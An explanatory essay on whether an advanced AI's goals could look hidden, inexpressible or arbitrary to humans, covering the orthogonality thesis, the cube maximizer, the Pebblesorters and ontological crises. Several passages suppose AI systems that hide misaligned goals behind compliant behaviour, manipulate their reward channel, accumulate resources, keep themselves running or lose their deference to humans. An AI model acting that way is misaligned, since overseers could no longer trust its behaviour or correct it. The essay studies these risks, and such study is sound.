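# Whether an advanced AI's goals could look opaque or arbitrary to humans, as human goals may look to an AI

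## What the question asks

AI safety researchers discuss the possibility that an advanced AI's goal will make no sense to its overseers, the people or groups responsible for checking and correcting it. The overseers might fail to find out what the goal is, lack the concepts to describe it, or describe it easily but see no point in it. Several writers add that human purposes could look just as pointless to a mind with a different make-up.

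### A cube maker and a joke teller

A standard illustration comes from *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It imagines an AI that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. A companion page, *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, calls this AI the "cube maximizer" and stresses that the AI has no mistaken beliefs about the world. The AI works out which action leads to the most cubes and takes it.

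A human who tells jokes can count the AI's cubes, guess what will happen to the next shipment of titanium, and state the AI's goal in half a sentence. But she cannot see why anyone would want the cubes for their own sake.

The AI can also understand a good deal about her. Good jokes share some complicated property, and *Orthogonality* holds that an outsider could learn to calculate whether a given remark has it. The AI could therefore predict which of her jokes will get a laugh. But it won't tend to bring about more laughter unless laughter happens to lead to more cubes.

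So each of them knows the other's goal, and neither values it. That knowledge is a premise of the story. With a real system, much of the difficulty lies in discovering that it has a goal such as making cubes, which its overseers would have to do for themselves.

### Goals, final and instrumental

A goal is whatever an agent's choices steer towards. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that social scientists often describe goals as a set of preferences, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent values each. It warns that such a ranking can oversimplify human beings because it leaves out subgoals, competing goals and constraints.

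One definition of goal-directedness from computer science uses only behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss this definition, by MacDermott and colleagues, which starts from a utility function, a rule giving each outcome a number for how good it is. A decision is directed towards that function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by supposing that it maximises the function. Their example is a mouse in a maze. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts its turns well if it keeps moving towards the cheese, but predicts nothing if it wanders at random.

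Neither definition requires feelings or anything like a human motive. The blog Cold Takes makes the same point with a chess program, which "aims" for checkmate in that it calculates and plans how to get there. But in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent denied that AI has goals of its own and blamed harm on human values imprinted into the model. Another chose to call any harmful action outside human intentions "pursuing a goal", even if the goal didn't come about the way a human's would.

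A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so serves a final goal. The same activity can be either. *Orthogonality* gives the example of one person who learns carpentry because she needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because he enjoys it. Similarly, a man who makes titanium cubes to earn money for his family's food puzzles nobody, because the cubes serve a purpose people understand. The cube maximizer makes them for their own sake, so no further purpose explains its behaviour. Most of the dispute about strange goals concerns final goals like this one.

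Alignment here means making an AI's goals match the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* gives roughly this definition and notes that, for present-day systems, people often use the word more loosely to mean control over visible behaviour, such as whether a chatbot can be made to use slurs. The difference matters because a system might pass every test of its behaviour and still have a goal that its overseers would reject if they knew of it.

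### How a network could acquire a goal that nobody wrote

Someone who wants to know what an ordinary program is for can ask the programmer or read the code. This does not work for a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together determine the output for a given input. During training, a program runs the network on an example and scores the output. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved the score, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this with more examples. Engineers call this gradient descent. They can also let the network act and reward the result, for instance when a human rater approves of an answer or a piece of code passes its tests. The adjustments then make the rewarded kind of behaviour more likely.

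The engineers choose the training examples and the scoring rule, but they do not write a goal into the network's weights. This is why the supplement to the book's second chapter describes AIs as grown, unlike handcrafted software. If the finished network steers towards any outcome, it does so because some pattern in its weights scored well in training, and several different patterns might have scored equally well. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier alignment research on how a learned goal may diverge from the training objective in new situations.

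### Hidden, inexpressible and arbitrary goals

People who call an AI's goals "opaque" may have any of three different conditions in mind.

A **hidden goal** is one that a person could state in human terms but that the overseer has not found. Suppose the overseers of an assistant believe that it aims at accurate answers, when it actually aims at answers its raters will approve of. As long as the raters can check the facts, both goals lead to the same answers. Seeking approval is a familiar and easily understood goal, but the overseers don't know that the assistant has it. Watching the assistant behave well for longer may not help them find out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives may look compliant or even helpful when such behaviour serves those objectives.

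A goal can also be merely hidden even if it is so unusual that no overseer would think to look for it. Pierucci and colleagues describe a parallel in science, where some writers call ideas "alien" if human researchers would probably never come up with them but could understand them once someone presented them.

An **inexpressible goal** is one for which humans have no adequate concept or usable description. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), a work in the philosophy of language, considers a data-mining system that sorts things into a category matching no predicate in our language, simple or compound. Suppose an AI acts to bring more things into that category. Its overseers might have located the category inside the network, measured when it is active and recorded how behaviour changes when they suppress it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could do all this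 without being able to say what the network is representing, and they call such internal distinctions xeno-representations. These overseers would have found the goal in one sense, but they could not write down what it is. They also could not fairly call it pointless without knowing what it is.

The lack of a word does not make a goal inexpressible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a machine has, a human lacks, and no one can effectively translate. It excludes those that the human could learn through effort, translation or a good explanation. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* likewise allows that people might eventually learn an unfamiliar category from enough examples, in which case a goal involving that category would be inexpressible only until they learned it.

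An **arbitrary goal** is one that an observer can state but sees no reason to pursue. The titanium cubes are one example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two more in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and one that calculates the decimals of pi forever. Both goals are easy to understand, but Bostrom calls aims like sand-counting "bizarre by our lights". He uses them to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

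An AI's goal can therefore meet any of these conditions without meeting the others. The approval-seeking assistant has a hidden goal that is easy to express and sympathise with. The category-filling AI has a goal that cannot be expressed, though its overseers may already know where it is in the network. The sand counter may tell everyone its goal, and people will still wonder why it pursues it.

Whether a goal is hidden, inexpressible or arbitrary depends on the observer, whose position can change. If overseers discover that a well-behaved assistant has been working towards titanium cubes all along, its goal is no longer hidden from them and now seems arbitrary instead. More investigation could reveal a hidden goal, and new concepts might make an inexpressible one expressible. But an observer could know everything about the cube maximizer's goal and still not see the point of it. It is therefore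 better to reserve the term "opaque goal" for goals that are hidden or inexpressible, and to treat arbitrariness separately.

### Strange plans for ordinary goals

People can also be baffled by an AI whose goal is familiar, because they cannot follow its plan. When a strong chess player sacrifices a piece, for example, spectators may not understand the purpose of the move even though they know the player wants to win.

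In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he cannot predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. He can only look for a good move using his own modest knowledge of the game, and he would guess the same move for a much weaker grandmaster. Yet if Kasparov plays that grandmaster, Yudkowsky confidently expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. He can predict the result without the steps because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and trusts his ability to achieve it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the next turn, but can be sure where the drive will end.

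Both predictions depend on knowing the goal. If the friend has not said where the car is going, the passenger, who already couldn't predict the turns, can't predict the destination either. Overseers would be in the same position if an AI's goal were opaque to them.

Someone who cannot predict an agent's plan may still know some limits on what it will do. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a beginner facing the best chess programs cannot imagine everything they might do on the board, but does know that they will not upset the board. Outside chess, the limits may be looser. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could devise clever and counterintuitive plans, perhaps using physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. Its final goal might still be as mundane as making paperclips.

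Conversely, an AI might take steps that look sensible, such as buying metal, saving money and protecting its power supply, in pursuit of a goal that no human could describe. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, so an observer could understand every step of such a plan and still learn very little about its goal. Whether humans can understand an AI's plan is therefore poor evidence of whether they could understand its goal.

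### The symmetry claim and its two parts

The symmetry claim is that human goals look as opaque or arbitrary to an AI as the AI's goals look to humans. On arbitrariness, *Orthogonality* says that if we call the AI's goal arbitrary, "the AI can call us 'arbitrary' right back."

The claim has two parts, and one could be true while the other is false. The first, **opacity**, is that an AI would have as much trouble identifying or expressing human goals as humans would have with the AI's goals. The second, **arbitrariness**, is that an AI that could state human goals accurately would still find no more reason to pursue them than humans find to make titanium cubes.

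The cube maker and the joke teller illustrate arbitrariness but not opacity, since each can state the other's goal. Another comparison, common in online discussion, is with chimpanzees. In the comments under *AI risk, new executive summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggests that humans may be no more able to grasp an advanced AI's goals than chimpanzees are to grasp human ethics, however patiently someone explains. Humans have a fair idea of what chimpanzees want, so if the comparison holds, the AI's goals would be opaque to us while ours would be quite clear to it. The symmetry claim would then fail for opacity, whether or not it held for arbitrariness. Other readers in the thread dispute the comparison, partly because humans and the AI would share a language.

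### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the argument come from several literatures whose writers were mostly trying to answer other questions. Bostrom and the supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discuss arbitrary goals to show that intelligence does not guarantee human values. The idea of an inexpressible goal draws on philosophers of language, who ask what an AI's outputs could mean, and on interpretability researchers, who ask whether human concepts are adequate for what they find inside neural networks. Work on hidden goals comes from people trying to test and measure what AI agents pursue.

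Pierucci and colleagues begin with two older sources, neither of them about AI. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, scientists study a sentient ocean and can record what it produces but never understand its thought. Jorge Luis Borges invented a classification of animals that looks absurd to anyone used to a different one. The ocean and the classification are strange in different ways, but the AI literature often calls both kinds of strangeness "alien". Evidence that a network uses unfamiliar concepts may therefore have no bearing on whether it has an unfamiliar goal.

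## Why one mind's goals look arbitrary to another

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It is a response to the objection, which many people raise, that a really intelligent machine would find something better to do than devote itself to titanium cubes. Bostrom used "intelligence" in a narrow sense, roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use such skill to pursue any goal, so even a superintelligent agent could have counting sand as its final goal.

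The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complex set of motives, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that the combinations are possible, which doesn't mean that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they want, or that nobody could predict what it would do. Designers who managed to build in a particular goal could expect the superintelligence to pursue it, and a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives.

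### Reading human motives into machines

Bostrom begins by warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. Compared with the full range of possible minds, those of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be very similar. Their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron, and someone who saw the two brains side by side might not know which was whose. Arendt and Hill seem about as different as two people can be only because we are used to comparing people with other people.

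He borrows another example from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and apparently never asked why a giant insect would. They treated her attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice. Someone who expects the cube maximizer to get bored with cubes makes the same mistake about boredom.

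An AI's goals could be less human-like than those of an evolved alien. The alien would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and if it came from a social species, it might resent freeloaders or worry about its reputation. Bostrom sees no reason why an artificial mind must care about any of these things for their own sake. He wrote this before companies trained AIs on vast amounts of human writing, which might give a model some human-like dispositions. But the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

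### Cubes for pay and cubes for their own sake

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument for the thesis with a person who makes titanium cubes only to feed her family. She has to work out where to get the metal, how to cut it and which machine to repair first. Cubes may well bore her, but she won't switch to something else unless it would also feed her family.

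Most of her reasoning is about what to do next to make more cubes, and it doesn't involve her family. A mind that chose its actions directly from the same calculations, without also considering money or children, would be as good at making cubes as she is. It would also have no more reason to stop, because it wouldn't choose its actions by working out what is interesting or meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for pay, there is another possible mind that simply makes them.

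One variant of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that pursuing a goal for its own sake is, in principle, almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else. This version makes it easier to see that the argument depends on the planning still working without the motive behind it. That is very plausible for a goal such as making cubes, but less obvious for one such as justice, where a person may have to ask why she wants it in order to decide what would count as achieving it.

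The argument also does not establish how likely anyone is to build such a mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They have a view about which preferences gradient descent favours, but they treat it as a separate claim and do not rest the orthogonality thesis on it.

### Pebbles and nests

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Its members think eating and mating are justified only because they lead to more sorting. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, though they agree about the small ones. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers copied it for centuries until educated opinion turned against such heaps. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It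 ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19, and even the side that favoured 1,957 reluctantly conceded.

A human reader can see the rule that the Pebblesorters cannot state. A correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number divisible only by itself and 1. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103. Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime" in the story, and one reader admitted in the comments that they had missed the pattern until someone else mentioned it. An outsider could understand what the Pebblesorters are doing better than they do and still see no point in it.

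The Pebblesorters are about to build AI. A few of them, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might decide on heaps of 8. Most of the others find this absurd. They have noticed that richer and better-educated societies come to agree about larger heaps, while their nearest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a heap of 9, which the Pebblesorters consider stupid. They are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see which heaps are correct, and that even an AI Biko had built to make heaps of 91 would become clever enough to rewrite its own goal.

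Readers tend to find this reasoning silly when it concerns pebbles, though some would accept it about kindness. The Pebblesorters are right that they have become better at recognising prime numbers over their history, and an AI would no doubt be better still. But that is no reason to think that a mind with no interest in prime heaps would start to build them.

One early commenter thought that the parable backfires, because a superintelligent AI would work out that the Pebblesorters had prime numbers in mind, so if they had programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make one of 8. That is probably true, but such an AI already aims at whatever the Pebblesorters mean by "correct". The same commenter accepted that, on the story's terms, an AI programmed to build non-prime heaps would be making no objective mistake.

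In the fifth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares return to prime numbers with a story about intelligent birds who evolved to feel deeply that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. The online supplement continues the birds' conversation. A boy-bird worries that if aliens don't care about correct nests, then correct nests must be arbitrary. A girl-bird answers that thirteen really is correct and nine really is incorrect, but that only birds like them are born asking which numbers are correct. Aliens who never ask that question aren't disagreeing with the birds, she says. She compares them to aliens with no sense of humour, whose existence would not prove that no joke is funny.

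The boy-bird then asks whether aliens who could travel between the stars would at least put the right number of stones in their nests, since this would take only a tiny fraction of their wealth. The girl-bird replies that he is picturing aliens who care slightly about correct nests but are too stingy to act on it, whereas the aliens she has in mind do not care at all. They might one day edit their own minds and add new goals, but she sees no reason why they would pick the birds' goals.

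The dialogue is uncomfortable to read because the birds feel about nests much as we feel about laughter. A human is sure that good jokes are worth having and that stones in a nest are just stones, while the birds are equally sure that the stones matter and the jokes don't. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this when they say that the AI can call us arbitrary too. They add that neither side will act differently because the other calls it arbitrary.

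### How humans came by their goals

The evidence that human goals are an accident of history comes from biology, since the birds and the Pebblesorters are invented. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. He had little doubt that the unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters without anyone thinking of interfering. He believed such creatures would still have a conscience, but would think different things were right.

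Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes the case more systematically. She lists six judgements that people of very different times and cultures tend to accept, including that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, that a person who has treated us well deserves good treatment in return, and that altruism deserves praise. Then she reverses each one. The view that we owe more to strangers than to our children, or that altruists deserve punishment, isn't self-contradictory, but creatures who lived by such views would have left few descendants, and hardly anyone holds them. Street takes this as evidence that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to treat another chimpanzee's help as a reason to help it in return.

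She describes the evolutionary details as speculative and does not assume that people inherit their moral opinions through their genes. On her account, selection worked on more basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and humans later became able to put such tendencies into words and question them. Culture and reasoning then shaped the result further.

Many of Street's examples are attitudes that selection might favour in other social species too. Goodwill towards strangers, or towards any being that can suffer, is harder to explain. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans had to predict one another to tell allies from enemies, and that the easiest way was for each to use their own brain as a model of everyone else's. People didn't keep these imagined feelings fully apart from their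 own, so they came to wince when somebody else dropped a rock on their toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred together into a more general kindness.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them instincts for exact degrees of kinship, with no warmth for anyone outside the family except under explicit agreements. An AI also could not begin with the human shortcut of using one's own brain to predict others, because it has no human body and does not start out with a brain like the ones it needs to predict.

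They think accidents of culture also shaped human values. They credit the Christian belief that God made all human beings with helping to end slavery, and they doubt that people would have come to reject slavery whatever path their culture had taken. The evidence for this is thin, since nobody can rerun history without Christianity, and they call their own story about empathy oversimplified. They say they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. This figure reflects their general outlook and is not an estimate, since there are no known aliens to count. Their girl-bird is more hopeful. She thinks love and friendship depend less on chance than humour does, and could arise in quite a few evolved species.

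Some human goals will probably seem less strange to an AI than others. It could see the use of staying alive, because survival helps with almost any goal it might have. Laughter isn't useful for nearly as many goals, and an AI that had never found anything funny might wonder why people go to such trouble for it.

People can also see their own aims from outside. In *The Absurd* (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that we cannot help taking our lives seriously, yet we can always step back and regard whatever we are serious about as arbitrary or open to doubt. He thought human life absurd because both attitudes persist in the same person. A grander purpose does not remove the absurdity, since we can step back from that too. Stepping back doesn't reveal a better set of aims either, so Nagel expected people to return to their old ones, perhaps with some irony. If a cube maximizer could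 take the same step, it might likewise find no further justification for making cubes and continue making them.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

When the boy-bird asks whether correct nests are arbitrary, the girl-bird says it depends on what he means. He might mean that their origin is contingent, that the birds could change their minds about them at will, that no argument could justify them to every mind, or that the rule for them is complicated to describe.

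A goal is contingent in origin if its owner would have had a different goal after a different history. Humour and prime-numbered nests are very probably arbitrary by this test, since the girl-bird's account of jokes and the story of the nests each rely on the peculiar evolution of one species. The cube maximizer's goal would be contingent on its training. But a contingent origin does not by itself discredit anything. The human ability to do arithmetic also evolved, and nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Someone who argues that a value lacks authority because of its origin needs a further premise.

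People often call a choice arbitrary when they could just as easily have chosen differently, as when picking a card. Neither humour nor the nests are arbitrary in this way. The girl-bird reminds her friend that he loves vanilla bird seed and could not make chocolate taste better by willpower. An AI might differ, because it might be able to rewrite its own code. Even so, Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, since a future self with other goals would no longer work towards the present ones. An AI's goal could therefore be easy to edit and still very stable. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

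The dispute over superintelligence is mainly about whether a goal can be justified to every mind. A goal is arbitrary in this sense if an intelligent mind could understand every argument for it and still not adopt it. Humour and prime-numbered nests both seem arbitrary in this way. An alien could learn which jokes are good and which nests are prime-numbered, but no argument would make it enjoy the jokes or want the nests. The cube argument supports the same conclusion for every goal, including human ones. If a mind could plan superbly while acting only on its calculations about cubes, no argument for doing anything else would be sure to move it.

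An argument can be good without persuading every intelligent mind. A student's failure to follow a proof doesn't refute it. The orthogonality thesis implies that some possible minds would ignore even the best case for kindness, but a person can accept this and still believe that the case is sound. The stronger claim, that human goals are as arbitrary as cubes because nothing counts in favour of either, is a claim about value that the cube argument does not establish.

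A goal may also look arbitrary because its description is long and detailed, with no obvious principle behind the details. Humour, for example, takes much longer to describe than prime numbers do, although the length of a description depends partly on the concepts the writer has.

### Would intelligent minds come to agree?

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover those truths and change its goals accordingly. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, connects this question to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume's followers think knowledge shows an agent how to satisfy its desires but gives it no reason to replace the basic ones. Kant's followers, as the post presents them, expect the desires of rational beings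 to converge. The post suggests that one way this could happen is through the search for knowledge, which any rational agent wants because it helps with every goal. In trying to understand the universe, a superintelligence might find a God or a cosmic purpose and freely adopt it.

Bostrom sympathises with Hume but does not rely on him. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them to act, an AI might be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but the man could still be excellent at prediction and at finding means to his ends, which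 is all that Bostrom means by intelligence. This reply protects his thesis but leaves open whether an AI capable enough to do science and philosophy would in fact lack the faculty for grasping moral facts.

Street challenges realists more forcefully, with a dilemma about how evolution is related to moral truth. If they are unrelated, natural selection has pushed human values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of our value judgements are probably mistaken. If they are related, realists have to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street rejects this on scientific grounds. Natural selection can explain why parents care for their children, because that care helps more children survive, without assuming that the parents noticed a moral fact. She concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them.

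Realists have answered her. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists have a defensible answer to the dilemma whether a particular claim about value is true or false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had about moral knowledge. This debate remains open, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on its outcome, because Bostrom's reply grants realists that moral facts exist.

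Convergence might not help humans anyway. The Oxford University Press post warns that people tend to imagine a superintelligence discovering values that favour them, or a God who cares about them. An AI designed to be friendly might instead conclude that humans do not matter and reluctantly set them aside. It would then regard human goals as errors, not merely as arbitrary.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that intelligence favours ethics, relying mainly on premises he thinks Bostrom already accepts. He starts from an AI that is supposed to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers could not answer in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at a touch. The AI would therefore have to learn what its final goal is.

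It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it has no standard, it has merely switched from one goal to another. Petersen proposes that the AI can adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, treating none of them as fixed. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

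Petersen next argues that an agent whose goals fit together must cooperate with its future selves, who will have to carry out its plans. For software that can copy and alter itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He then adds a step of his own, extending the chain back to the AI's designers. They gave the AI its task, so their purposes help determine what the task is. Since they wanted clips that hold paper, the AI would learn to make useful ones. There is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's. The AI would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

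The backward step seems the weakest. An AI could know exactly what its designers wanted and regard this as a fact about its history. People who learn that natural selection favoured their ancestors for leaving many descendants do not usually resolve to have as many children as they can. Real AIs also probably don't get their goals the way Petersen describes, because gradient descent can change what a network steers towards without the network reasoning about what it ought to want. Petersen himself concedes that an agent that aims to maximise suffering might be perfectly coherent, and he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough for programmers to specify exactly, such as an object of a given alloy, shape and size, which might well include a titanium cube.

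The May 2026 LessWrong post *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED’s core argument)* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares by arguing that any superintelligence able to maintain itself would value the true, the beautiful and the good. Accurate beliefs would help it act effectively, and a sense of beauty would guide it towards simple, widely applicable theories. To keep itself going, it would have to distinguish what is good for it from what is bad for it, and this distinction would come to shape all its thinking.

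A commenter objected that these sound like instrumental goals, which an AI would have whatever its final goal was, and that an AI might find more beauty in spirals than in human beings. The post's author replied that the three values are among the most basic of those instrumental goals, and cited human history as evidence. As people have become better able to meet their own needs, more of them have begun to care about animals and the environment. The Pebblesorters reasoned similarly from the history of their heaps. But a trend among creatures who already feel sympathy is weak evidence about a mind that may never have had any. The author also doesn't claim to predict how a superintelligence would treat humans. The rest of the argument is compatible with an AI that values truth and elegant theories and judges its success by how many cubes it makes.

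### Are paperclips a fair example?

Examples such as paperclips, sand and titanium cubes may make the case look stronger than it is, because anyone would call such goals empty. A real artificial mind's goals might be as rich as human ones, and a person who saw no point in them might be like a listener who at first hears only noise in an unfamiliar kind of music but later comes to love it. Petersen's questions about staples and flimsy clips support this objection somewhat by showing how much detail even a goal as dull as making paperclips would need.

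Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that real AIs are unlikely to want anything as simple as cubes. They say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that gradient descent tends to produce complex, weird and unintended preferences. Cubes are useful in the argument because nobody can suspect that the AI has noticed some hidden merit in them, so the AI clearly wants them without having made a discovery or a mistake. A richer example need not change this conclusion. The Pebblesorters have philosophers and have fought wars over principle, and they destroyed, with regret, a heap of 91 gemstones, each of a different type and colour. Most readers can understand all this and sympathise without wanting to sort pebbles themselves.

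A goal's complexity may still affect how an observer responds to it. An observer can more easily dismiss a cube maximizer as stupid than a civilisation with a history of argument about heaps, and someone who spends long enough among the Pebblesorters might come to enjoy sorting pebbles. Bostrom thought in 2012 that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about gradient descent, the AIs that people train are more likely to have goals too complex to state in half a sentence.

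## Goals that human concepts may not express

How long it takes to state a goal depends on which concepts the speaker has. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can state the Pebblesorters' rule in a few words. Someone without the concept of division would have to list the correct heaps one at a time, 25 of them below 100 and 168 below 1,000, and would never finish. In the same way, a goal might be short and natural for an AI to state but too long for us to state, because the AI draws a distinction that we don't.

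### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent's ontology is the set of things and distinctions it uses to represent the world. Its goals must refer to something in that ontology. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, on a University of Chicago website about existential risk, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) This AI's model of the world must include paperclips, or it couldn't tell whether there were more of them.

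A goal can lose its meaning when an agent's ontology changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear at all. The agent now has a better model of the world but no way to tell which states in that model satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can make any plans.

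Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever physics it believes in. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, for example, tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to change the outside world. The reward is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate the reward.

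He proposes translating the goal instead. A function matches each state in the new ontology with one or more states in the old one, and the agent values the new state by how good those old states were. He looks for the function that best lets each model imitate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict the same sensations.

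De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times and kept the best translation, which matched each end with the corresponding old end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end kept its full value and the other squares had none, so the agent still wanted to stand where most people would say it should.

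The translation works less neatly for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5. The agent would then place some value on standing on a square that did not exist in its old model, and the original goal does not determine whether it should.

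De Blanc presents his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical when there are many, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions don't change. The corridor is also an easy case, since the two models differ by one square. Translating from quantum states to atoms would involve models that differ far more.

An ontological crisis could also affect a goal that designers chose for safety. Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it is willing to follow instructions and accept correction or shutdown, even if its values are imperfect. The Chicago essay raises the worry that a corrigible AI could revise its ontology so thoroughly that it stops believing human beings exist. Nobody knows what deferring to humans would then require of it. The author is unsure how serious the problem will be in practice.

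In both of de Blanc's examples, people understand the ontology in which the goal was first written. He notes that people may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience. A neural network learns its ontology during training, so its goal may never refer only to things its overseers recognise.

### How much longer a goal can become

Computer scientists can make the idea of a long description exact. Let K_A(x) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program in language A that produces x. Here x is the rule that says which outcomes achieve a goal. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently showed in the 1960s that if A and B are universal languages, meaning that one can write any computer program in them, then

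K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a translator, a program in A that can run any program written in B. The proof is short. Take the shortest description of x in B and put the translator in front of it. Together they are a description of x in A, though there may be a shorter one. The same translator works for every x, so c does not depend on x.

Suppose an AI represents the world in terms of B, in which its goal takes 20 bits to state. Its overseers use A, in which the shortest statement of the goal takes 220 bits, so the translator must be at least 200 bits long. Suppose the overseers also use a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

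The AI's goal starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in B, or about one in a million, but only 2⁻²²⁰ in A, or less than one in 10⁶⁶. A more familiar goal that takes 20 bits in A would start with 2²⁰⁰ times that weight. To give the two goals equal weight, the overseers would need the equivalent of 200 independent observations, each twice as likely under the strange goal as under the familiar one. If both goals lead to the same behaviour, observing it won't change their relative weights.

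The overseers are reasoning correctly, but someone who used B and followed the same rule would take the strange goal seriously from the start.

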